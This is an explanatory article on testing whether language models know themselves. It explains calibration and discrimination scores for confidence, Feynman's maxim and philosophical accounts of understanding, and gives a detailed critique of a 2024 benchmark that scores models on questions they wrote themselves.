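# Whether language models have an accurate self-model: tests of self-knowledge and of understanding through creation

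## What a language model could know about itself, and how accuracy is scored

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and people often ask them about themselves, such as whether they are sure of an answer, whether they can handle a job, or what they would do in some situation. A model's self-model is whatever in it produces its statements and predictions about itself. It is accurate if those statements and predictions match the facts about the model. Self-knowledge, in the sense that researchers can test, means being right about oneself. This leaves open whether a model has experiences of any kind.

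Accurate self-knowledge has practical uses. A reader who sees "I'm certain" in a model's answer may decide not to check a citation. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, has to judge its chances of success before starting a task where failure would have serious consequences. Developers cannot observe a model in every situation it will encounter, so they would like to be able to ask it how it would behave and trust the answer.

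### How a model produces an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller numbers to "your" and "that". To write text, the software picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They answer questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability and, once that word is added, does the same for "Darwin".

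Because of this sampling, a model can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but the *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. A researcher who asks each question only once will therefore count some lucky answers as knowledge.

The probability of a word is also different from the probability that an answer is right. The 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how the text continues. If a true answer can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. And when a user asks for a confidence figure and the model writes "90%", that figure is also generated text, and it need not match either the word probabilities or the truth.

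Nothing a model writes carries over from one run to the next unless software puts it into the input. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a model as a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next token. That sequence, called the context, is the model's only input. In the standard method, described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer's program sends Claude the whole conversation again with every request. The program can include replies that are labelled as Claude's but that Claude never wrote. Products that seem to remember a user keep notes outside the model and add them to the context.

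A fresh session is a new run in which the model receives only what someone pastes in. A model given its own essay this way has no memory of writing it, so it is in much the same position as any other reader, except that the same network wrote the essay. Liu recommends checking mathematical proofs in fresh sessions, where the model receives the finished proof and its references without the earlier reasoning, which might distract it.

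The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, do persist between sessions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, changes the weights. The result is strictly a different model, so a description that was true before may be false afterwards. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe their own conduct, found that fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour.

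### Four objects of self-knowledge

Anyone testing whether a model "knows itself" has to specify which facts about the model they mean. Researchers have focused mostly on four kinds.

A model can be right or wrong about which facts it knows. Suppose a user asks when the library in a small town opened, and the model replies "I know this one". The model may or may not have learned the date in training, so its reply could be true or false. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a trivia question in one session and asked in another whether it knew the answer. Separate sessions prevent the model from reading its own answer and endorsing it.

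A model may know every fact relevant to a task and still fail at one of the steps, so knowing which tasks it can complete is different from knowing which facts it knows. For example, a model that knows its own abilities would correctly predict whether it can repair a spreadsheet that has stopped adding up. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately.

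A model also makes claims about what its own text contains. For example, it may write a cover letter, then report that the letter is under 200 words and mentions the applicant's night shifts. Anyone, including the model, can check this by reading the letter. Text is unusual among the four because it contains all the evidence needed to check such claims. Some tests of this kind draw on the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. Others concern authorship, such as a task in which a model must pick which of two passages it is more likely to have written, which *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes.

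Lastly, a model could know how it tends to behave. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot whether it would stand by a correct answer if the customer insisted it was wrong. If the chatbot says yes, testing that claim means putting it in that position many times and counting how often it keeps its answer. Even an accurate prediction may be weak evidence that the model knows about itself in particular, because most AI assistants behave alike in many respects and a generic description will fit most of them. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour as well as their answers about themselves did.

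Success with one object of self-knowledge does not imply success with another. A model could judge its performance accurately on trivia but poorly on programming. Researchers have mostly studied these objects separately, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists judging one's own answers, predicting one's own behaviour and describing habits acquired in fine-tuning as separate findings by different groups.

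### Agreement, accuracy and introspection

A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" each time, its answers agree perfectly but are all false. The same can happen with claims about itself: a model may always answer that it can multiply two twelve-digit numbers unaided, and always fail. Disagreement does reveal an error when a question has a single right answer, because at least one of the conflicting answers must be false.

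Some published scores mix consistency with accuracy. Li and colleagues measure what they call self-image by asking a model questions such as its favourite ice cream flavour, ten times each. The score for a question is the sum of the squares of each distinct reply's share of the ten, so ten replies of "vanilla" give 1 and an even split between vanilla and chocolate gives 0.5. The calculation uses no independent fact about the flavour. Yet the benchmark averages this score with accuracy scores, such as the one for knowing what one knows, into a single figure for self-awareness, which a model could raise just by repeating itself more.

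Introspection is a stronger notion than accuracy. A report counts as introspective only if it draws on the internal state that it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- The description must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- The influence must run inside the model. A model that notices from its earlier replies that it keeps returning to one subject has learned something true, but it learned it the way an outsider would.
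- The model must register the state as a state before reporting it. Suppose someone stimulates a network so that it leans towards the word "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and fall into "love" merely because that word is now the likeliest.

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design). It learned to say this in training, without needing to inspect itself. Lindsey also concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth condition. A related idea is privileged access, which means that a model has information about itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks.

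Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer needs only an accurate self-assessment from the model, whether it comes from introspection or from having read that language models are bad at long multiplication. The source does matter to anyone who hopes that models can report things about themselves that no outside test would reveal.

### Scoring yes-or-no reports

The simplest score for self-knowledge is how often a model's self-report matches the outcome. But as Park and colleagues point out, a model that answers 90% of trivia questions correctly can say "yes, I know this" to every one and match 90% of the time, without any information about the particular question. On very hard questions, saying "no" every time works just as well.

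In Park and colleagues' results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash said "yes" to nearly all of the questions (96%) and had the highest match rate of three commercial models, at 91%. Park and colleagues also computed a measure that compares how often a model says "yes" when its answer is right with how often it does so when its answer is wrong; a score of 0 means that the reports carry no information. Gemini had the lowest score of the three, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

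### Scoring confidence

A probability gives more information than a yes or no, and it can be scored for both calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get five right. The first gives every answer 50% confidence, so it is calibrated but doesn't discriminate. The second gives its right answers 95% confidence and its wrong answers 90%, so it discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

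| Model | Confidence given | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A | 50% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

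In Model A's 90% group the accuracy is 60%, a gap of 0.30. In its 50% group the accuracy is 40%, a gap of 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Model B has one group with 50% confidence and 50% accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Model A is also overconfident on average, with a mean confidence of 70% and a success rate of 50%.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often one would win a bet that the correct answer has the higher confidence. Model A has five successes and five failures, which make 25 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the failure has the higher confidence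 in 4, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60. All of Model B's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.50, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates every confidence by the same amount keeps the same score, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A's three confident successes add 0.01 each, its two confident failures 0.81 each, and its five answers at 50% add 0.25 each. The total is 2.90, so the score is 0.29. Each of Model B's answers adds 0.25, so its score is 0.25. Because the difference is squared, a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states c, the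 expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p.

Model B is perfectly calibrated and has the better ECE and Brier score, but its confidence figures don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so they don't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Model A's figures are too high, but they help a little. A user who checks the five answers with lower confidence will find three of the five errors, while checking five at random would find two and a half on average.

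Weather forecasters met this problem long before language models existed, and they split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term averages the squared gaps rather than the gaps themselves. Resolution measures how far the success rates of the different confidence groups lie from the overall success rate. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and is 0.25 for both models. Model A therefore scores 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29, and Model B scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot add resolution. For example, relabelling Model A's 90% as 60% and its 50% as 40% would reduce its calibration term to 0 and leave its resolution at 0.01.

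| | Model A | Model A, relabelled | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

After relabelling, Model A matches or beats Model B on every measure. Relabelling cannot do the same for Model B, because Model B gives every question the same number. A fair test would choose the new labels on one set of questions and score them on another.

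Real models show the pattern too. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared small Qwen2.5 models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It stayed close to the overall success rate, as Model B does. Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones better, so a model's consistency can be useful evidence of its accuracy, though the two are different.

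The two measures can also rank the same model's self-predictions on two tasks in opposite orders. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely it was to solve each problem before it tried. On mathematics its ECE was 0.188 and its AUROC 0.500. On logic puzzles its ECE was worse, at 0.341, but its AUROC was better, at 0.767. Judged by calibration alone, the model knew itself better in mathematics, even though its confidence there did not separate the problems it would solve from the ones it would not. AwarenessBench scores confidence as 1 minus ECE, so a model that gave its own average success rate as its confidence on every question would get a perfect score.

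Estimating any of these numbers reliably takes many more than ten questions. Even if Model A's 90% confidence were perfectly calibrated, it would get three or fewer out of five questions right about 8% of the time. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. For stated confidence, Ghosh and colleagues got 0.037 with fifteen groups and 0.033 with ten, from the same answers.

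## Whether being able to create something shows understanding of it

A tester can check a language model's self-knowledge by having it write something, such as a paragraph or a mathematics problem, and then questioning it in a fresh session about what it wrote. If the model answers wrongly, the tester may conclude that it did not understand its own work. In *Can I understand what I create?*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) took the idea for such a test from Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

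### Feynman's sentence and its converse

The sentence was on Feynman's blackboard at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) when he died in 1988. The Caltech Archives hold a photograph from that year titled *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death*. When scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome, they encoded a version of the sentence in its DNA. Esposito, in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, quotes their version with "build" in place of "create".

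Feynman's sentence means that if he cannot create a thing, he does not understand it. This is equivalent to "if he understands a thing, he can create it". The converse, "if he can create a thing, he understands it", does not follow.

| Case | Feynman's sentence | The converse |
|---|---|---|
| Can create it and understands it | possible | possible |
| Can create it but does not understand it | possible | impossible |
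| Understands it but cannot create it | impossible | possible |
| Can do neither | possible | possible |

People can create something without understanding it, as when a cook bakes good bread from a recipe without knowing why dough rises. Feynman's claim that he did not understand what he could not create also has apparent exceptions, since a seismologist can understand earthquakes without being able to make one. Defending his claim requires taking "create" to mean something like working out the explanation for oneself.

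Tan and colleagues ask whether a model really understands the questions and solutions that it created, which they call the "reverse version" of Feynman's sentence. They believe a truthful person who sets a question and understands it can answer it later without difficulty, so a model with self-knowledge should score nearly 100%. This expectation depends on the converse of Feynman's sentence, that being able to create something implies understanding it. A model that creates questions and cannot answer them would be a counterexample to the converse, but it would be consistent with Feynman's sentence.

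The converse has more support in an older line of thought, which historians call the maker's knowledge tradition. Esposito traces it from the school of Hippocrates in ancient Greece through Francis Bacon to Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples. In 1710 Vico argued that the true (*verum*) and the made (*factum*) are interchangeable. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, follows another scholar in reading "true" here as "intelligible to its maker". If the two are interchangeable, each implies the other. Both implications appear in the lines of Vico's that open Dallas Baptist University's *Introduction to Giambattista Vico's New Science*. "We demonstrate geometry because we make it" goes from making to understanding, while "If we could demonstrate physics, we could make it" goes from understanding to making, as Feynman's sentence does.

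But Vico had a demanding idea of what making involves. He held that God understands nature because God contains and arranges all the elements of things, inside and out, while human beings see them only from outside. People can understand the points and lines of geometry because they fully make them. Someone who plants an acorn has not made an oak in this sense. It is unclear whether a language model makes its paragraphs in Vico's sense, because it learned its words and patterns from people's writing, though human writers did not invent their words either. Esposito concludes only that making is a necessary condition for comprehension and "perhaps not the sufficient" one.

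### The argument from creation

To get from a low score to a lack of understanding, a tester needs something like this argument:

1. Anyone who creates a question with understanding can later recover its answer.
2. People do this almost perfectly.
3. Language models do not.
4. So language models do not understand what they create.

The conclusion follows from the first and third premises alone, so the argument does not strictly need the claim about people. That claim makes the first premise more believable. People are the one clear case of creators who understand, and if they could not answer their own questions, a model's failure to answer its own would not be a sign that it lacked understanding.

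The conclusion is also broader than the premises allow. If a model writes 100 questions and later recovers the answers to 70, the argument applies only to the other 30. The 70 correct answers don't show that the model understood those questions, though, since it could have guessed or recalled a memorised fact.

### When the maker cannot recover the answer

The first premise fails for some questions that are easy to make and hard to answer. Someone can multiply the primes 61 and 53 on paper to get 3233, and then ask which two primes have 3233 as their product. The maker already knows the answer because they built the question from it. A solver with no shortcut has to try dividing 3233 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and succeeds on the sixteenth attempt, with 53.

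A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a human lifetime. If the person who chose the primes lost her record of them, she could not recover them either. She would still understand the question thoroughly, and could explain how she made the number, why it has exactly two prime factors, and why finding them is so hard. So a person can fully understand a question she created and still be unable to recover its answer.

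Creating a puzzle doesn't require being able to solve it, but people usually miss this because the creator remembers the answer. A teacher who asks her class to factor 3233 on Monday can answer on Tuesday because she remembers 61 and 53, which takes no mathematical understanding. A model in a fresh session has no such memory, so a fairer comparison would be with a teacher who finds the puzzle ten years later and has to solve it from scratch.

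Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone who has both 300-digit primes can have a computer multiply them and compare the product with the number in the question. So the objection is weaker against a test that shows the model the planted answer and asks whether it is correct. But a stranger could check the primes as well as the question's maker could, so passing such a test would not show that the model has any special understanding of what it created.

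Most planted answers are much easier to recover than the factors of a 600-digit number. For example, a person who makes up a word problem with the answer "12 apples" can normally solve it again without notes. The factoring example therefore matters more for tests whose questions are much harder to answer than to write.

### How well people do

Tan and colleagues say that creating a question naturally makes it easy for its creator to answer. The psychological studies that come closest to testing this looked at how people judge their own explanations, choices and arguments. They did not have people write questions, forget them and answer them later.

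In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported an "illusion of explanatory depth". *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

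This result fits Feynman's original claim that we don't understand what we cannot create. People tried to create an explanation, found that they couldn't, and concluded that they had understood less than they thought. This shows that people misjudge their own understanding, but not that they fail to understand things they have made, because they hadn't designed the objects they tried to explain, such as zippers. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge themselves much more accurately on facts, stories and procedures than on explanations. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their understanding, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence.

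A second kind of study secretly swaps people's choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 of these trials (13%), and on no more than 26% when later mentions were counted. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The experimenters named the effect choice blindness.

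These people may have noticed the switch after all. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people in two experiments and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more on switched trials, whether or not they reported a switch. The researchers concluded that people often notice but don't say so, perhaps out of politeness or because they hardly care which picture they get. Some of the comparisons used few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had usable data for switches they never reported. Still, a participant's silence is weak evidence that they missed the switch.

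Preferences between faces also have no right answer, so neither study tests whether people can answer their own questions. A third experiment comes closer because it used logic problems and showed people their own reasoning. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked 237 people to solve five short logic problems, choosing from five possible answers and writing an argument for each choice. Immediately afterwards, the participants saw each problem again with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and told the participant that their original answer had been a different one.

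When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53% said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. A second experiment with 174 people gave almost the same figure, 58%. On a test of how often people stand by what they wrote minutes earlier, those who missed the trick in the first experiment would have scored 44%. Even if everyone who noticed it had stood by their argument, the whole group would have scored only about 74%.

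These people mostly benefited from rejecting their own arguments. In the first experiment, they rejected 66% of their invalid arguments and 41% of their valid ones, and the share with the valid answer rose from 41% to 62%. Of the 60 people who rejected their own argument, 42 ended up with the right answer as a result. A score based on agreement would count all 60 as failures. It could also count a model as failing if the model writes a question with a wrong answer and later answers it correctly.

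There are reasons to be cautious about the 56%. Participants who rejected their own argument believed they were keeping their original answer, and they might have judged the argument less harshly if nobody had told them that they disagreed with it. Discover magazine, in an article also called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggested that the people who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention. Consistent with this, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had not. There is less concern here than in the study of faces that people noticed the trick but kept quiet, because the researchers described it and asked about it directly. In the second experiment they also promised half the participants that they would be paid regardless of their answer, and this made no significant difference to how many reported noticing.

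So the claim that people answer their own questions almost perfectly is an assumption, and for reasoning problems the most closely related evidence counts against it. A model's score on such problems would be easier to interpret if compared with the scores of people who had written similar questions and had time to forget them.

### Questions about a text in plain view

A defender of these tests can reply that many of their questions are very different from factoring. In Tan and colleagues' example, a model is asked to write a paragraph of exactly 56 words. When it is given the paragraph in a separate run and asked how many words it contains, it answers 63. Nobody needs notes to answer this question, because the words are all there to count, and a patient ten-year-old could count them almost perfectly. The premises about creators and about people both seem true for questions like this.

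The reply works, but it also makes the model's authorship irrelevant, because any reader should be able to find an answer that is visible in the text. To learn about self-knowledge, a tester would need to give the model other people's paragraphs as well. If a model counts the words correctly in 5 of 100 paragraphs of its own and 5 of 100 by strangers, it is bad at counting words, and we can't conclude anything about how well it understands its own work. If it counted correctly in 60 of the strangers' paragraphs but only 5 of its own, the difference would need explaining.

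The mistake in the illustration could also have been in the writing. If the paragraph has 63 words, the model counted correctly but failed to follow the original instruction. Counting the words with a short program would show which mistake the model made.

Even a real counting error has little to do with understanding what a paragraph means. A reader can understand a letter completely without knowing how many words it has, and can count the words of a letter in a language she cannot read. A better question would depend on the meaning and have its answer in the text. If a model writes a story about a car crash, a tester could ask whom the narrator blames. Answering requires no notes or hard calculation, so a wrong answer would be much better evidence that the model had not understood its own story.

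### Understanding as a set of abilities

Which failures count depends on what understanding is. In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that to understand why something is so is to grasp how it is related to the reason for it, and that this brings a set of abilities with it. In the passage that Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, quotes, Hills mentions being able to:

- explain why the thing is so;
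- do the same in similar cases;
- draw the right conclusion on learning the reason.

Sullivan illustrates the idea with a house fire that started when old 9-volt batteries sparked in a box. A fire marshal explains this to the homeowner, who then understands how the fire began and how tape over the ends of the batteries would have prevented it. The homeowner tells his young daughter only that the house burned down "because old batteries caught fire". She has a true belief about the cause and can repeat it to her friends, but she can't say how a battery could start a fire or why the ones in her toys never have.

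A model that writes a correct sentence about the fire has done no more than the daughter could. To find out whether it can do what her father can, a tester would have to change the details of the case and ask, for example, whether the fire would have started if the batteries had been in separate plastic bags, or if the box had held old batteries with both terminals taped over. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sullivan also quotes, connects understanding with the ability to answer such "what if things were different?" questions.

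On this view, creating something can be evidence of understanding, but it exercises only some of the relevant abilities. Teachers can rely on partial evidence because people who have some of these abilities tend to have the others. A student who can write a clear explanation of the fire can usually answer questions about it too, so an examiner doesn't have to ask all of them. Making the same inference about a language model requires separate evidence. A model might correctly define a palindrome as a word that reads the same in both directions and then offer "banana" as an example. A correct definition normally shows that a student can apply the concept, but it would not show that about this model.

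Philosophers would describe such a model differently. Hills treats the ability to draw the connections as essential, so on her account a model that could only recite explanations would not understand why they hold. Paulina Sliwa thinks that someone like the daughter understands why the house burned down, but only to a very limited degree, because she knows less about it than her father. Sliwa would presumably say the same of the model, as long as she accepted that it knew anything at all. Hills and Sliwa could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the model understands. Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities, but she thinks they are cognitive abilities of the kind that ordinary knowledge requires, not practical skills like pottery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* covers several rival accounts, including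 one on which understanding is well-connected knowledge.

Sullivan uses pottery to distinguish an ability from a lucky success. A beginner playing with clay on a wheel may happen to produce a vase, but she cannot yet make vases, because she could not do it reliably. A model that writes one paragraph of exactly 56 words may be in the same position, since sampling is partly random.

A failure can also mislead, because a model may have an ability that it can't use under the conditions of the test. Sullivan, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, points out that a skilled potter keeps her skill while she is asleep, even though she can't use it then. Similarly, a model that miscounts when it has to reply with a single number may count correctly if it can write out the words and number them.

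## Testing a model on questions it wrote itself

In June 2024, Tan and colleagues turned the converse of Feynman's sentence into a score for how often a model's answers about its own work match the intended ones. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and five small models that anyone can download: Llama 3, Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen1.5. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But researchers still use tests of this kind, and the paper gives enough detail to work out what the score measures.

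### The procedure

Each item takes two sessions. In the first, the tester asks the model for a text, x, that should have a particular answer, a. In the second, a fresh session, the tester pastes in x, asks the question and records the model's answer, â. The model is the generator in the first session and the validator in the second. The self-knowledge score is the share of items on which the two answers match:

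score = (number of items with a = â) ÷ (number of items)

For the 56-word paragraph, a is 56 and â is 63, so the item scores 0. The test is cheap because nobody has to count the words and no experts have to write an answer key.

For word counting, Tan and colleagues asked for 100 paragraphs, one of each length from 50 to 149 words. Their other tasks also had about 100 items each. They usually specified the answer in the request because models that choose their own answers tend to repeat themselves.

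| Task | What the model writes | Question in the fresh session | GPT-4 | Range over the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | A paragraph of exactly 56 words | How many words are there? | 0.03 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Repeated word | A paragraph using a keyword a set number of times | How often does the word appear? | 0.46 | 0.10–0.46 |
| Facts | The name of a celebrity born on a given date | Is this statement true? | 0.71 | 0.15–0.92 |
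| Paper number | The title and archive number of a research paper from a given month | What is this paper's number? | 0.13 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Maths | A hard school problem with a given answer | Is this the correct answer? | 0.24 | 0.14–0.93 |
| Inequality | A hard inequality to prove | Is this inequality true? | 0.51 | 0.29–0.83 |
| Code | A Python program with a given result | What is the result? | 0.08 | 0.07–0.84 |

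With 100 items, chance could easily move GPT-4's maths score of 0.24 down to 0.17 or up to 0.33. Tan and colleagues also print an average for each model, but three of the seven averages do not match the model's scores. Llama 2 has the best printed average, 0.47, but its seven scores average 0.41, level with Qwen. Even correct averages would mean little, because a model that guesses will match half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a paper's archive number.

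As with the 56-word paragraph, a mismatch does not show whether the model made its mistake when writing or when checking. In the paper-number task, the model may also invent a paper, and then it can match only by inventing the same number again. A model that replied "I can't find that paper" would score 0, even though that is the most accurate answer available.

### Comparing two of the model's answers with each other

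Tan and colleagues also tried several versions in which the score doesn't depend on the original request. In dual generation, they gave the model the paragraph it had written and asked for a new one with the same number of words. They then asked for the word count of each paragraph in separate runs and checked whether the two answers matched. Llama 3's word-count score rose from 0.00 to 0.66 under this rule, but it had not improved at counting. When Tan and colleagues counted the words in its original paragraphs themselves, Llama 3 had got none of the 100 right. A model that answered "100" for every paragraph would get a perfect score on dual generation.

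Another version edits a text in a way that should not change the answer. Moving the first sentence of a paragraph to the end does not affect how many prepositions the paragraph contains, so a model that counts correctly will give the same number before and after. Llama 2 gave the same number 93% of the time and GPT-4 only 30%. In a related test, the tester asks the model for, say, the fourth word of a paragraph, adds a word at the start, and asks for the fifth. Llama 2 gave the same word in 99% of cases, and in 94% when the tester deleted a word instead.

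Despite these excellent scores, Llama 2 scored 0.00 when Tan and colleagues replaced the word in question and asked for it again. The replacement was now the right answer, whatever the model had said earlier, so Llama 2 was evidently not finding the word at that position. One explanation is that it always answered with the paragraph's keyword. The paragraphs came from the repeated-word task, so each had a prominent keyword, and a model that gave it every time would score 1.00 on the first two tests and 0.00 on this one.

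### What the score measures when the answer is yes or no

Three of the seven tasks (facts, maths and inequalities) end in a yes-or-no question, and the matching answer is always "yes". Tan and colleagues do not analyse how this affects the score, but the algebra is short. Let g be the share of generated items that are correct, so that the celebrity really was born on that day or the problem really has that answer. Let h be the share of correct items that the validator accepts, and f the share of wrong items that it accepts. Then:

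score = g·h + (1 − g)·f

The first term comes from correct items that the model rightly accepts. The second comes from wrong items that it accepts by mistake, and these raise the score just as much. Suppose half the items are correct:

| Validator | Accepts correct items (h) | Accepts wrong items (f) | Score when g = 0.5 | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
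| Good judge | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always says yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Always says no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

When half the items a model writes are correct (g = 0.5), a perfect judge and a coin flip both score 0.50, while a model that approves everything scores 1.00. Better judgement can lower the score. If a model accepts 90% of correct items and cuts its acceptance of wrong ones from 50% to 10%, its score drops from 0.70 to 0.50. A perfect judge's score equals g, the share of items written correctly, so it measures how well the model writes to order, not how well it understands the result.

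A further experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that yes-saying happens in practice. They altered the items so that the answer should change, for example by moving the celebrity's birthday back one day, and asked again. Mistral, which had the best score on facts, confirmed 92% of its own dates, but its answer changed in only 4% of cases when the date was shifted. It therefore accepted two different birthdays for the same person in at least 88% of cases. Tan and colleagues do not report this last figure, but it follows from the other two.

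It is not entirely clear what the 4% measures. Tan and colleagues define it as the share of items on which the model's two answers differ. By that definition, GPT-4 must have rejected the planned answer and accepted the altered one for at least 75% of its maths problems, which is hard to believe. The numbers make more sense if they are the share of altered items to which the model said "no". Mistral's 88% holds on either reading. The following table, recalculated from the published scores, uses the second reading.

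| Model | Accepts own date | Accepts shifted date | Difference | Accepts planned maths answer | Accepts altered answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
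| Gemma | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Qwen | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

On facts, no model's answers depended noticeably on the date. Mistral scored 0.92 because it nearly always said yes, and Gemma scored 0.15 because it nearly always said no. Neither showed any sign of distinguishing the two birthdays. The scores therefore mostly measured each model's readiness to say yes, though Tan and colleagues describe the models as usually consistent on this task.

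The table does not establish that the models knew nothing about these birthdays. If the altered items are all wrong, and a model accepts them as often as its own mistakes, the difference in the table equals g × (h − f), where g is the share of the model's original items that are correct, and h and f are the rates at which it accepts correct and incorrect items. The difference is zero if the model cannot tell right dates from wrong ones (h = f), but also if it never named a person with the right birthday (g = 0), because then both the original and altered dates are wrong. Looking up the celebrities' birthdays would show which explanation applies.

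In maths, every model accepted the planned answer more often than the altered one, so they had some ability to judge. But the self-knowledge score still ranks them strangely. GPT-4 came fifth of seven. It accepted almost no altered answers, so its low score may mean that only about a quarter of its problems had the planned answer and it correctly rejected the rest. It may also mean that GPT-4 rejected many good problems. Without solving the problems, nobody can tell. Tan and colleagues report how four of the models did on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, and there the order is almost the reverse:

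| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Self-knowledge score in maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 77% | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 0.58 |
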